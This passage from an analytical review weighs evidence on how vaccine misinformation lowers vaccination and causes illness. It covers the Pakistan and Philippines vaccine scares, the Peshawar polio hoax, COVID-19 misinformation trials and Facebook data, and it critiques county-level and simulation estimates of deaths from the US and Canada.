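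The evidence on vaccination itself is less clear. In February 2018 a health undersecretary said that only 60% of children were getting their scheduled vaccines, against a target of about 85% (Santos, 2018, *Dengue vaccine panic in Philippines*). Officials whom Reñosa and colleagues interviewed in 2020 remembered coverage falling sharply. But according to Fortune, coverage was already dangerously low before the scare. *Bridging the Gap*, a study of childhood vaccination up to 2022, found only a slight decline after 2017 in the completion of several routine vaccines.

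The measles outbreak of 2018–2019 was the largest in the World Health Organization's Western Pacific Region, and polio also returned in 2019. Some of the harm from measles appears years later. *Subacute Sclerosing Panencephalitis after Measles Outbreaks, the Philippines, 2007–2022* (Palisoc, Ramones and Jamora, 2026) reviewed 20 children admitted to one hospital with a delayed complication of measles that is almost always fatal. Four of them had probably caught measles during the 2018–2019 outbreak, and more cases may follow.

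The evidence isn't strong enough to link the dengue scare to what happened to these children. Everyone in the Philippines lived through the scare, so, unlike in Pakistan, there is no unaffected group for comparison. The two confidence surveys are three years apart, and other events in between, including the change of government, could have contributed to the fall in confidence. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* found that confidence also fell sharply in Indonesia over the same years, so some of the Philippine fall might have happened anyway. The Philippines had also had measles outbreaks in 2010–2011 and 2013, long before Dengvaxia. The scare probably made the later outbreak worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

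### How distrust spread to other vaccines

The CIA's drive used a hepatitis B vaccine, but parents in Pakistan became less likely to vaccinate their children against polio, measles and diphtheria. In districts with more Islamist support, parents also became less likely to consult formal medical services for sick children, and mothers became more likely to give birth with a traditional attendant.

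In the Philippines, officials interviewed by Reñosa and colleagues thought that distrust depended on how a vaccine was delivered. Parents mainly rejected vaccines that came through schools and community campaigns, as Dengvaxia had, and some mothers suspected that a measles campaign was a trick to give their children Dengvaxia. Consistent with this, one official said that coverage of a school deworming programme, which involves no vaccine, had dropped from 63% to 32%.

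The Taliban's rumours in Pakistan centred on polio, but the estimated effect was about as large for measles as for polio. An estimate of harm that counts only the vaccine named in a false claim could therefore be too low.

### A hoax in Peshawar

In both countries the distrust grew from a real wrong or a real risk, which the authorities could not deny. The White House could only promise that the CIA would not use vaccination programmes as cover again. Officials can in principle show that a fabricated video is false. That is a reason to expect a fake to do less damage, and not to use the 12% to 20% falls in Pakistan to estimate its effect.

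On 22 April 2019, videos spread online in Pakistan falsely claiming that polio drops had made children in Peshawar ill. In one, a man tells the children around him to pretend to be unconscious. Dawn's *Dreadful rumours stoke hostility to polio eradication campaign* reports that police arrested him, and that an inquiry traced the stories to two schools that had repeatedly refused vaccinators. First Draft's *Vaccine case study* reports that parents took 25,000 children to the city's hospitals that day, a mob burned down a clinic, and attackers killed two police officers and a health worker within a week. The government suspended its polio drive on 27 April, even though the province's health minister had announced on the first night that investigators had found nothing wrong with the vaccine.

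Parents across Pakistan refused the vaccine 990,000 times that month. In the city of Nowshera, refusals rose from 256 in March to 88,000 in April. Part of that jump may reflect a bigger drive in April, since parents can refuse only when a vaccinator calls. Polio cases rose from 12 in 2018 to 144 in 2019, but the hoax can't account for the whole increase. Hsu, Kader and colleagues (2019) found in *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* that the share of sewage samples containing the virus had been rising since mid-2017, and they also blamed poor management of the vaccination drives. Parents said that 70% of the children who caught polio in 2018 and most of 2019 had already had at least four doses. Some of those parents may not have told the truth, since there were reports in 2019 of parents faking the ink mark that vaccinators put on children.

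The hoax does not isolate the effect of fabrication either. First Draft links the region's suspicion of vaccines to the CIA's drive eight years earlier. Health workers had also added vitamin A, which can cause stomach pain, to the drops, so some children may really have felt ill. People already had reasons to believe the fake, and its effect on people with no such history could be much smaller. The hoaxers needed only a phone and some cooperative children, so AI would have saved them little work. AI would be more useful to someone without access to a school in Peshawar, who could now make a similar video for any town with a real grievance against its health service.

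## How much vaccine misinformation lowers willingness to be vaccinated

The scares in Pakistan and the Philippines changed what parents did, but people in both countries heard true and false stories together, and many already had old grievances. To measure the effect of a false claim by itself, researchers have to control who sees it. Two large studies of COVID-19 vaccines did this. One showed false posts to people in the UK and the US, and the other combined experiments with Facebook's data on what Americans had seen. Both measured whether people intended to be vaccinated, not whether they were.

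### A trial in the UK and the US

*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 8,001 adults, about half in the UK and half in the US. The trial ran online from 7 to 14 September 2020, nearly three months before the UK approved its first COVID-19 vaccine. In each country, about 3,000 people saw misinformation and about 1,000 saw factual posts.

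Participants said whether they would accept a new coronavirus vaccine for themselves, both before and after seeing five images of posts. They could answer "yes, definitely", "no, definitely not" or one of two unsure options in between. The researchers chose false posts that had circulated widely on social media that summer. One claimed that the vaccine would "literally alter your DNA", and another that 97% of recipients would become infertile. The British and American groups saw different false posts but the same factual ones, such as an announcement that the University of Oxford's vaccine had produced a good immune response.

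Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, misinformation lowered intent to be vaccinated by 6.2 percentage points in the UK (95% interval 3.9 to 8.5) and 6.4 points in the US (4.0 to 8.8), compared with factual posts. Misinformation that sounded scientific lowered intent more than memes did.

*Measuring the Impact of Exposure to COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Vaccine Intent* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports the raw answers. Among British participants who saw misinformation, the share who would "definitely" accept the vaccine fell from 54.0% to 47.6%, while it hardly changed among those who saw factual posts. The share who would accept it or leaned that way fell from 85.6% to 78.8%. The share who would "definitely" have the vaccine to protect other people started higher and fell further, from 63.4% to 54.4%.

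The American result is less reliable than the British one. The share answering "definitely" fell by only 2.4 points among people who saw misinformation, from 41.2% to 38.8%, which means much of the published 6.4-point effect depends on the comparison with the factual group. The two American groups also differed from the start. People aged 18 to 24 made up 23.2% of the factual group but 8.5% of the misinformation group, a gap that chance would almost never produce in a sample of 4,000. Statistical adjustment can correct some of this imbalance, but the British groups were much better matched.

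### What five posts in a row can show

The trial is good evidence that false posts can change the answers people give a few minutes later, but it is poor evidence of how much misinformation lowers vaccination across a whole country, and Loomba and colleagues warned against using it that way. Participants could not scroll past a post, and none saw one because a friend had shared it. Outside the trial, many people would have seen none of the five posts, while others would have seen dozens like them.

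Some participants had already seen similar claims, so the trial measured the effect of seeing five more. In the UK, people who said at the start that they would definitely refuse the vaccine were more likely to have seen such posts in the previous month than people who said they would definitely accept it. If those earlier posts had already made them unwilling, the trial missed that harm because their willingness could not fall any further.

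de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, suspected that the questions themselves had contributed to the fall. After every image, participants had to say whether it made them less inclined to have the vaccine. Someone who has answered that question five times may report being put off because the researchers seem to expect it.

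De Saint Laurent and colleagues ran three experiments without those prompts. In the first, in June 2021, 1,269 people who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine saw three headlines. The comparison group saw three true, neutral headlines. Another group saw two neutral headlines and an invented one against the vaccine, such as a claim that a former Pfizer employee had been in a fatal crash when about to expose the vaccine's side effects. The invented headline did not detectably change people's intentions to get vaccinated. In the third experiment, seeing the same false headline several times made it seem more accurate but did not substantially change intentions.

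These results rule out a large effect from one headline, but not a small one. The first experiment had a 90% chance of detecting a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The British fall from 54% to 48% in the share of willing people is only about an eighth of a standard deviation, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that size. Its participants also saw one false item, while Loomba and colleagues showed theirs five.

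### The Facebook study

The second study, by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (*Science*, 2024), used Facebook's data on how many users had viewed each link. They reasoned that a post can do widespread harm only if many people see it and it changes the minds of those who do. They estimated how many people saw the posts and how much the posts changed their minds, then combined the two estimates.

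To estimate persuasion, the researchers ran randomised experiments in which people saw headlines from vaccine stories and then reported their vaccination intentions. The experiments had 18,725 participants in total, according to a summary of a later talk, *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025). The headlines came from 130 stories, some in mainstream newspapers and some already known to be false. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where Allen and Rand worked, one feature of a headline reliably predicted its effect, whether or not the headline was true: how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for a person's health. *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that false claims, such as the one about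 microchips in the vaccine, lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points.

The researchers could not test every story this way, because Facebook users widely viewed 13,206 vaccine-related links between January and March 2021, the first three months of the main American rollout. Instead, they had a separate group of people rate headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning, and combined such ratings with language-processing software to estimate how persuasive each link would be.

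The last step was to weight each link's predicted effect by its views and average the result over Facebook's roughly 233 million American users. A hypothetical town of 10,000 users shows why this step matters. If 100 of them see a post about microchips that lowers each reader's intention to be vaccinated by 3 points, the town's average falls by 0.03 points. If half the town sees a headline about a nurse who died a week after her dose, and it lowers each reader's intention by 1 point, the average falls by 0.5 points. The headline is a third as persuasive as the microchip post but lowers the average about 17 times as much, because fifty times as many people see it.

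Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intention by 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered it by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. A flagged link did more harm to each person who saw it, but flagged links received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links, or 0.3%.

The smaller figure is easy to check by hand. The 233 million users viewed flagged posts 8.7 million times, or about one view for every 27 people. In the experiments, a false claim lowered willingness to be vaccinated by 1.5 points. Dividing that by 27 gives about 0.056, close to the published 0.05. At that level of exposure, a flagged post would have had to be many times more persuasive than anything in the experiments to matter much.

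The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after getting the vaccine. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for all the flagged links. The article acknowledged the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline strongly implied the vaccine was to blame, and most people who see a headline on social media never open the article.

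### Weak points in the 46-fold gap

The gap is between content that fact-checkers flagged and content they did not, rather than between false and true content, because fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what people post. Sites with a low credibility rating received 5.1% of the views in the Facebook data, about 17 times the share that flagged links received, and some of their unflagged stories were presumably false. Facebook's policy was also to show flagged posts to fewer people, so the low figure for flagged misinformation may partly reflect successful moderation. The same posts might have done more harm if nobody had checked them.

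The study also covers only links, so it would miss images and videos posted without one, including images like the false posts in the trial by Loomba and colleagues. Nobody can tell from these data how much harm such posts did.

Both the 0.05 and the 2.28 may also be too high because participants in an experiment read the headline, while Facebook users may scroll past it and still be counted as having seen it. The average user had about 12 views of vaccine-related links in the three months. If later alarming headlines move people less than the first, estimates based on separate headlines will overstate the combined effect. This would inflate the larger figure more, since few people saw even one flagged link.

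### The dispute over how much misinformation matters

A week after the Facebook study appeared, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argued in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (*Nature*, 2024) that journalists and public intellectuals exaggerate how much false content people see and how much it affects them. Watts co-authored both papers.

Budak and colleagues point out that a count of views means little without the total, because big platforms produce big numbers. The 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the US in early 2023 had 776 million views, which was 0.04% of all views. Untrustworthy websites accounted for 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election, and between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic in the US, the UK, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. When researchers counted television as well, fake news sites made up about 0.1% of what Americans watched and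 read.

Exposure is also very uneven. Budak and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. They argue that most of these people seek it out, and that recommendation algorithms play a smaller part than the public believes. Misinformation cannot lower uptake among people who already refuse vaccines, so a million views among them would prevent fewer vaccinations than a million views among people who are undecided.

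That study of unevenness ended before the pandemic, however. In early 2021 the *Tribune* story alone reached more than a fifth of Facebook's American users, so doubt about vaccines was no longer confined to a small group of enthusiasts. Budak and colleagues would probably agree, since they name mainstream media and politicians as a main route by which false claims reach large audiences. They also say their conclusions rest mostly on research in the US and Western Europe, and they expect people elsewhere to see more false content. In 2020 only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding and removing false or misleading content went to countries outside the US.

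*Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024) argues that the amount of misinformation is not negligible under a reasonably inclusive definition, and that misinformation affects important beliefs and behaviour. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same people, explains that researchers usually count visits to sites known for fabricated stories, which leaves out true facts selected or framed to mislead. A false story can also reach people who never saw the original, because friends and respectable news outlets pass on the gist of it.

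Much of this disagreement is about what to count as misinformation, since the two sides largely agree that people seldom see outright fabrications. If the *Tribune* headline is accurate news, then misinformation on Facebook lowered intention to be vaccinated by 0.05 points per user. If it is misinformation, the figure is between 0.05 and 2.33, depending on how many of the other unflagged stories were also misleading. van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, count the headline because it implied a cause for which there was no evidence. Defining misinformation as any false or misleading claim would also include it. But a wide definition has a drawback, because a news outlet can't simply ignore a doctor's death after a vaccine while officials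 are investigating it. Some of the drop in intention may have come from the death itself, in which case a more careful headline would have prevented only part of it.

The other disagreement is about what causes vaccine refusal. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that misinformation should not be ignored and that it shapes specific beliefs, such as that vaccines cause autism, but they deny that this makes it the cause of refusal. They argue that mistrust and polarisation are confounders that lead people both to accept false claims and to refuse vaccines, and that people who lost access to the claims would still refuse.

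Tay, van der Linden and colleagues argue in their reply, *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (2026), that distrust makes people more receptive to false claims and that false claims deepen the distrust. The earlier article by Tay and colleagues compares this to a fire, which needs both oxygen and somebody to strike a match. If a suspicious parent would have had her child vaccinated had she not read a particular post, then her distrust and the post both caused the refusal.

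In the British trial, participants were randomly assigned to see the false posts, so prior mistrust cannot explain why those people's intentions to be vaccinated fell further. Altay and Mercier are therefore wrong if they mean that misinformation has no effect of its own on intentions. They could still be right that mistrust explains most refusals, since the effect was only a few points among people whom researchers made to look at the posts.

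### Whether the effects last

None of these experiments followed people long enough to learn whether the effect wore off. Budak and colleagues cite research showing that effects on attitudes and beliefs tend to fade quickly, and conclude that harm is less likely to build up in typical news readers than in the few who see such content constantly. However, van der Linden and colleagues report that repetition increases belief in a claim, with the largest gains in the first few viewings. In the experiments by de Saint Laurent and colleagues, though, the extra belief did not carry over into intentions.

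The effect of misinformation on vaccination could depend a good deal on when people see it. A headline read on the morning of an appointment may lead someone to skip the dose, even if its effect would have faded within days. In early 2021 most younger Americans could not yet book a vaccine, so the effect of some of what they read in January would have had months to fade before they had to decide.

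The most careful recent summary of trials, *Impact of Exposure to Health Misinformation on Belief in Health Misinformation* (Schmid and Bauer, 2025), concerns belief. It combined 14 randomised trials with 18,115 participants, each comparing people who saw health misinformation with people who saw something neutral. Misinformation raised belief in the false claim by an average of 0.24 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.38), which researchers usually call a small effect. The effect was 0.41 for longer pieces and 0.06 for short statements, and the interval for short statements included zero.

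This effect is much smaller than the effects on belief that van der Linden and colleagues describe as typically very large. The difference may come from the kinds of claims tested. Laboratory studies often use invented events, about which participants have no prior opinion, whereas almost everyone has heard something about vaccines.

The weak result for short statements is consistent with the Facebook study, which tested headlines and also found tiny effects. If participants gave their intentions on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of perhaps 35 points, a fall of 1.5 points would be about 0.04 standard deviations. That is well within the range Schmid and Bauer found for short statements, although they measured belief instead of intention. An ordinary experiment would need about 10,000 people in each group to detect such an effect reliably, so the smaller experiments that found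 nothing were too small to detect it. Effects of this size matter only when a headline reaches tens of millions of people.

### From intention to vaccination

van der Linden and colleagues rank the effects of misinformation by how close they come to action. They describe the effects as considerably smaller for attitudes than for beliefs, and small for intentions. For behaviour there is little direct evidence. Simply Psychology's *Psychological Impact Of Health Misinformation* summarises a review of 64 studies in which two trials measured activism, and none measured a health behaviour such as having a vaccine. Most of the studies that measured intentions found no effect or mixed results.

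Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the unflagged vaccine-sceptical content. Allen calls this a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). A fall of 2.28 percentage points in vaccination intentions among 233 million users is equivalent to about 5.3 million lost intentions, so the estimate implies that somewhat more than half of those intentions would have led to a vaccination.

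The British survey by Sim and colleagues provides a rough check on the 3 million estimate. Each one-point drop in intention was associated with a fall in vaccination of about 3 percentage points among people who had rated their intention between 5 and 10, and about 11 points among those between 0 and 5. If the 2.28 points are on a scale from 0 to 100, they equal a little under a quarter of a point on the survey's scale. The loss would then be about 1.5 million vaccinations if the headlines mainly affected people who were already fairly willing, and about 6 million if they mainly affected people who were already doubtful. Three million is a reasonable middle figure, but the true number could easily be half or twice as large. Some of the people who were put off would also have been vaccinated later, as many undecided people in Britain and Poland were.

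Studies of actual behaviour avoid the conversion but lack random assignment. Van der Linden and colleagues describe a comparison of 166 countries from 2000 to 2018, in which a one-point rise on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation on social media was associated with a 2-point drop in vaccination. They also cite research on American counties, where the amount of vaccine misinformation that people shared on Twitter predicted vaccine hesitancy two to six days later. De Saint Laurent and colleagues point out that, in research of this kind, areas where people share more false claims may simply have more residents who already doubted the official advice. One meta-analysis that van der Linden and colleagues discuss found the reverse order, with people's behaviour during the pandemic predicting which conspiracy theories they later believed.

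Natural experiments are more convincing. An Italian study cited by van der Linden and colleagues found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced childhood vaccination. Tay and colleagues describe another natural experiment, which used the position of cable television channels because it affects what people watch and varies almost at random between American localities. People who watched unreliable news sources as a result did less social distancing early in the pandemic. As in Pakistan, false claims seem to have changed what people did as well as what they said. In Italy and the US, the claims reached the public through established media with large audiences, which also accounted for most of the lost vaccination intention on Facebook.

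## Estimates of COVID-19 cases and deaths caused by misinformation

Experiments can show how many people a false claim deters from vaccination, but estimating the resulting illness and death requires a model of the epidemic. Three groups have built such models for COVID-19. One attributes 8 deaths in the United States to antivaccine tweets. Another attributes 2,800 deaths in Canada to the belief that the pandemic was a hoax or exaggerated. The third models a worst case for the United States, in which 47 million more people catch the virus. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers used different methods to decide what to attribute to misinformation.

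### Antivaccine tweets in American counties

Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) tested whether American counties that received more antivaccine tweets later had fewer people vaccinated between February and August 2021. Their preprint estimated that the tweets led 750,000 people to refuse a vaccine. The journal version, *Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths* (2026), estimates about 14,000.

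The researchers began with the standard SIR model, which sorts a population into people who are susceptible to a disease (S), infected (I) or recovered (R). They added a group for vaccinated people (V) and divided the susceptible into those willing to have the vaccine and those unwilling. The share of susceptible people who are unwilling is α. Two equations describe infections and vaccinations in a county of N people:

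dI/dt = βSI/N − ρI

dV/dt = νS(1 − α)

In the model, susceptible people catch the virus at a rate that depends on how infectious it is (β) and on the share of residents who have it, and infected people recover at rate ρ. Willing people get vaccinated at rate ν. Nobody catches the virus after vaccination, and nobody who has turned against the vaccine changes their mind. The second assumption is strong, because many of the unwilling people in the British and Polish surveys were later vaccinated.

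A further equation describes how hesitancy grows:

dα/dt = (γₚ + γₑE)(1 − α)

E is the county's exposure to antivaccine tweets, and γₑ is the rate at which each unit of exposure makes willing people unwilling to be vaccinated. γₚ covers every other reason for turning against the vaccine, such as television or a worried neighbour. The whole study depends on γₑ, because a value of zero would mean the tweets had no effect.

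Nobody knows which tweets each person saw, so the researchers estimated exposure from retweets. For each county, they averaged the number of antivaccine tweets posted in the places whose COVID-19 tweets its users retweeted, weighting each place by its share of those retweets, and divided by the county's population. For example, if a county of 50,000 people takes 80% of its retweets from a place that posted 100 antivaccine tweets in the past eight days and 20% from a place that posted 600, the weighted average is 200 and exposure is 0.004 tweets per resident. The preprint's estimate of γₑ was 0.21 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.26). At that rate, if 20,000 residents were still willing and unvaccinated, about 17 would turn against the vaccine each day because of the tweets.

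The researchers could match about a tenth of the tweets to a county, which left 26 million. Software they had trained on labelled examples marked 2.2 million of these as antivaccine. It classified about 94% of a test set correctly, but a program that never marked anything would have been right about 92% of the time. It got 0.74 out of 1 on a stricter score that penalises both missed tweets and false alarms. These mistakes are more likely to have weakened the measured link with vaccination than to have created one. The label also covers some tweets that only express a low opinion of the vaccine, so it is not an exact measure of misinformation.

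### Why the number of refusals fell

Bollenbacher and colleagues estimated the number of vaccine refusals by measuring how much a day's exposure changed vaccinations the next day, multiplying this effect by each county's exposure, and adding up the results. In the preprint, they measured the effect in people per county, with one antivaccine tweet per resident meaning 757 fewer vaccinations a day. But counties range from a few hundred residents to ten million, so the same drop cannot apply to all of them. In a revised manuscript from August 2025, they divided by each county's population and thanked reviewers for finding an error. The revised total was 14,086 refusals, with a 95% interval of 11,414 to 16,759.

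The preprint's interval was 572,000 to 926,000, far from the corrected figure. Such intervals measure the uncertainty in the fitted numbers assuming the formula is right, so they cannot show that the formula is wrong.

The new total of 14,086 may well be too low, for a different reason. In the model, someone who turns against the vaccine on 1 March is still unvaccinated in August, but the revised formula counts only the vaccinations lost on the day after each exposure. It therefore leaves out people who decided against the vaccine in March because of a tweet and would otherwise have been vaccinated in April.

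Bollenbacher and colleagues also ran the model with exposure set to zero in every county, which does count such people, and got 980,000 more vaccinations than in the real data. The revised manuscript describes that result as compatible with 14,086, although it is about 70 times larger. The one-day formula would produce a gap of roughly this size, since an exposure halfway through the 192-day period has consequences for another 96 days. The researchers may also not have rerun the simulation after their corrections, in which case 980,000 could be out of date. Either way, the 14,000 in the published abstract is a doubtful summary of what the model implies.

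### From refusals to deaths

The researchers then needed the risk of death for an unvaccinated person in 2021, which they worked out from national totals. For each day they divided the death rate in the whole population by

v(1 − λ) + (1 − v)

where v is the share of people vaccinated and λ is the vaccine's effectiveness against death, which they set at 0.94. If half the population is vaccinated, this comes to 0.53. A day on which one person in a million died would then mean a rate of about 1.9 per million among the unvaccinated. Adding up the days from February to August gave 57 deaths per 100,000 unvaccinated people. The same method, with an effectiveness of 0.93 against infection, gave 3,870 confirmed cases per 100,000.

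Multiplying 750,000 refusals by these rates gives 29,025 cases and 428 deaths, which round to the preprint's reported totals of 29,000 and 430. The methods section states that vaccination might have prevented 93% of the cases and 94% of the deaths, and that the totals take this into account. But the totals do not include this adjustment, which would lower them to about 27,000 cases and 400 deaths.

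The published abstract has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its estimate of 545 cases comes from multiplying 14,086 refusals by the unadjusted rate, and the adjustment would lower it to about 507. The estimate of deaths is 8 either way. The August 2025 manuscript gives 511 cases, close to the adjusted figure, but in one place it mistakenly reports 511 cases and 8 deaths as rates per 100,000 people.

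| Refusals | Where the number comes from | Deaths at 57 per 100,000 | Deaths after the 94% adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750,000 | 2024 preprint | 428 | 402 |
| 14,086 | Revised manuscript | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 980,000 | Simulation without antivaccine tweets | 559 | 525 |

The rate of 57 is an average, and probably too high for the people in question. It includes deaths in February and March 2021, when most younger adults could not yet get a vaccine, so refusing one could not have caused their deaths. Twitter users are also younger than average, and COVID-19 is much less dangerous to the young. The formula also treats vaccinated and unvaccinated people as otherwise alike, although the oldest were vaccinated first.

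Other omissions make the totals too low. The count stops in early August, before most deaths from the Delta variant, and many people who had refused vaccination by then were still unprotected that autumn. Bollenbacher and colleagues also left out anyone who caught the virus from a person the tweets had dissuaded from vaccination. For these reasons, they call their totals lower bounds.

### Whether the tweets caused the refusals

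The researchers describe the link between the tweets and lower vaccination as causal, and they accounted for several confounders. Their model gives each county its own starting level of hesitancy, so hesitancy already present at the start is not attributed to Twitter. The term γₚ accounts for national changes in opinion. Their effect estimate also allows for hesitant people seeking out antivaccine tweets. A version of the model in which hesitancy spreads by word of mouth within a county gave similar results.

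The study included two further checks. Shuffling the exposure figures among counties made the link with hesitancy disappear. The pattern of retweets between counties also had no correlation with the pattern of Facebook friendships, which suggests that the exposure measure does not reflect what people were reading on Facebook. Neither check rules out other confounders. If conservative counties both retweeted more antivaccine accounts and had other reasons to avoid the vaccine, shuffling would remove the resulting link just as it would remove a causal one. The second check does not rule out the influence of talk radio or local politicians, because these do not depend on Facebook friendships.

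The model's weakest point is that it uses the same γₚ and vaccination rate ν for every county, although counties differ in their starting hesitancy. If hesitancy grew faster in Republican counties during the summer because vaccination had become a political issue, the model could represent this only through the tweets. If those counties also had high exposure, the difference would be included in γₑ.

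The exposure measure could add to the problem. It divides by the population of the receiving county, so a county with the same retweeting habits as another but a tenth of the population counts as ten times as exposed. Small counties are mostly rural, and rural Americans tended to get vaccinated more slowly for reasons that include politics and distance from a clinic.

Bollenbacher and colleagues also assume that nothing affects both the availability of vaccines and exposure to antivaccine tweets, but age might. In early 2021, a county full of young adults would have had few people eligible for a dose and probably many people on Twitter. The model has no separate group for children under 12, who were not eligible until that autumn. Some of the 113 million people the preprint classed as unwilling in August 2021 were probably children who had not been offered a vaccine.

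The model predicted vaccinations and cases better than a simpler one. But the simpler model left out hesitancy, so the comparison shows only that including hesitancy improves the predictions. A better test of the tweets' effect would have kept hesitancy and removed only γₑ.

*A population level study on the determinants of COVID-19 vaccination rates* casts more doubt on the link. Across 855 counties, it found no significant association between the share of a county's vaccine tweets that linked to low-credibility sources and the share of its residents who were unvaccinated. Earlier work using the same Twitter measure had found one, but this study accounted for education, Fox News viewership and other factors, which may explain the earlier result. Tweets may still have had an effect. If they deterred between 14,000 and 980,000 of 337 million people from getting vaccinated, the effect would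 be between 0.004 and 0.3 percentage points, which a comparison of counties could easily miss.

Giaccherini, Kopinska and Rovigatti (2023) used a stronger design in Italy. They relied on an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how much antivaccine opinion people see but affects their vaccination decision in no other way. They derived it from the structure of Twitter networks and matched tweets from 2013 to 2018 with Italian health records. A rise of 10 percentage points in antivaccine sentiment lowered coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine by 0.43 percentage points and led to 2.1 extra hospital admissions per 100,000 residents. These admissions were recorded, not inferred from a death or infection rate. The method fails if the network is connected to vaccination in some other way, for instance because people follow others whose local health services are like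 their own. Still, the study supports the view that antivaccine posts lower vaccination, and that even a large shift in what people see has a modest effect.

### A worst case on a contact network

In *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2025) simulated one wave of infection under the best and worst conditions they could justify, to see how much worse an epidemic could get if people were very easily misled. They did not try to estimate what happened in 2021. Menczer also worked on this study.

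The study started with about 2 million American Twitter users who had posted about COVID-19 vaccines. It classified users as misinformed if they had shared a link to a low-credibility news site, or if they had retweeted at least a threshold number, φ, of the accounts that had shared such links. In the worst case φ is 1, so a user who retweeted a notice about a local vaccine clinic would count as misinformed if the account that posted it had once linked to a low-credibility site. In the best case φ is 20, and the retweet rule adds very few users to the misinformed group.

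The researchers then built a network of about 20 million simulated people in 341 counties, matching each county's population and its split between Republican and Democratic voters. They used mobile phone data from 2019 to set how often people from different counties met. Each person had 25 contacts on average, the normal daily number before the pandemic.

Infection spreads along these contacts. Within each group, misinformed and ordinary, susceptible people catch the virus at a rate

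β = pk

where k is the number of contacts and p is the chance of transmission at each contact per day. For ordinary people p is 0.01. An infected person stays infectious for five days, so in a population of ordinary people each case would lead to about 0.01 × 25 × 5 = 1.25 others. For misinformed people p is 1, which means that they are certain to catch the virus within a day of a contact becoming infected. Nothing like this happened with COVID-19. Many people who shared a home with a patient never caught it.

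DeVerna and colleagues estimated that the share of the population infected over the whole wave was 14 percentage points higher in the worst case than in the best case. This is a relative increase of 32%, which implies that about 44% were infected in the best case and about 58% in the worst. The worst-case peak came two weeks earlier and was six times as high. Nationwide, the difference amounts to nearly 47 million more infections, with an estimated medical cost of more than $143 billion.

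The 14% figure depends on two improbable assumptions: that one exposure is enough to mislead anyone, and that a misled person gives up every precaution at once. In the trial by Loomba and colleagues, even five false posts in a row changed few people's minds. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that their transmission values are somewhat arbitrary and that they assumed misinformation causes risky behaviour.

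The result is presented as a bound on the harm, but it isn't a strict one. People who had shared low-credibility links are misinformed in both cases, so the comparison leaves out whatever harm came from their own behaviour. The most extreme values also do not guarantee the largest effect, as a simplified version without the network shows. When half the population was misinformed and only three times as likely to catch the virus as everyone else, 29.3% more people were infected than if all had behaved alike. The two versions are not directly comparable, however.

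The simplified version is more useful for showing that misinformation can harm people who never believed it, because careful people become ill more often when they mix with careless ones. This finding does not depend on the exact numbers. When the misinformed mostly met each other, ordinary people were safer and the misinformed were worse off. The calculation by Bollenbacher and colleagues leaves out this harm to nonbelievers.

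### Canadians who thought the pandemic was a hoax

The largest estimate of deaths comes from the Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023), which the Canadian government requested. An expert panel commissioned a simulation of everyone in Canada aged 12 and over from 1 March to 30 November 2021, a period with two waves of COVID-19. The modellers compared what happened with what would have happened if certain people had been vaccinated as soon as they were eligible.

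The main scenario assumed that people who agreed in surveys that COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated had been vaccinated on time. This would have meant 2.3 million more people vaccinated, 198,000 fewer cases, 13,000 fewer hospital admissions and 2,800 fewer deaths. A summary by the Council of Canadian Academies also lists 3,500 fewer patients in intensive care and 299 million dollars saved in hospital costs. Another scenario assumed the same for people who agreed that vaccines cause many problems and that somebody is covering them up.

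The modellers therefore never measured how much misinformation anyone had seen. They attributed all the missing vaccinations in this group to the belief, and the belief to misinformation. Both steps are doubtful. Some of these people would have refused vaccination anyway, as Altay and Mercier argue about refusal in general, and may have called the pandemic exaggerated to justify a decision they had already made. "Exaggerated" is also vague, and a healthy 20-year-old could have thought the news overstated the danger to people his age without believing anything false.

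The scenario also assumes that former doubters get vaccinated on the first day they can, but many Canadians who believed every official warning still waited a few weeks for an appointment. Some of the 2,800 deaths are therefore due to ordinary delay rather than misinformation.

The Council calls its figures conservative because they leave out doctors' fees, the strain on hospitals and the chance of new variants. These omissions mostly affect the cost estimate and do not offset the assumption that all of these people would otherwise have been vaccinated at once. If only one in ten would have been, and they were typical of the group, the estimate would fall to about 280 deaths.

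*Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines Cost the United States $2 Billion from Hospitalizations* (Higgins, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar simulation for the United States in 2021. Three of its four authors also built the Canadian model, so agreement between the two studies would be weak evidence that either is right.

### Why the estimates differ so much

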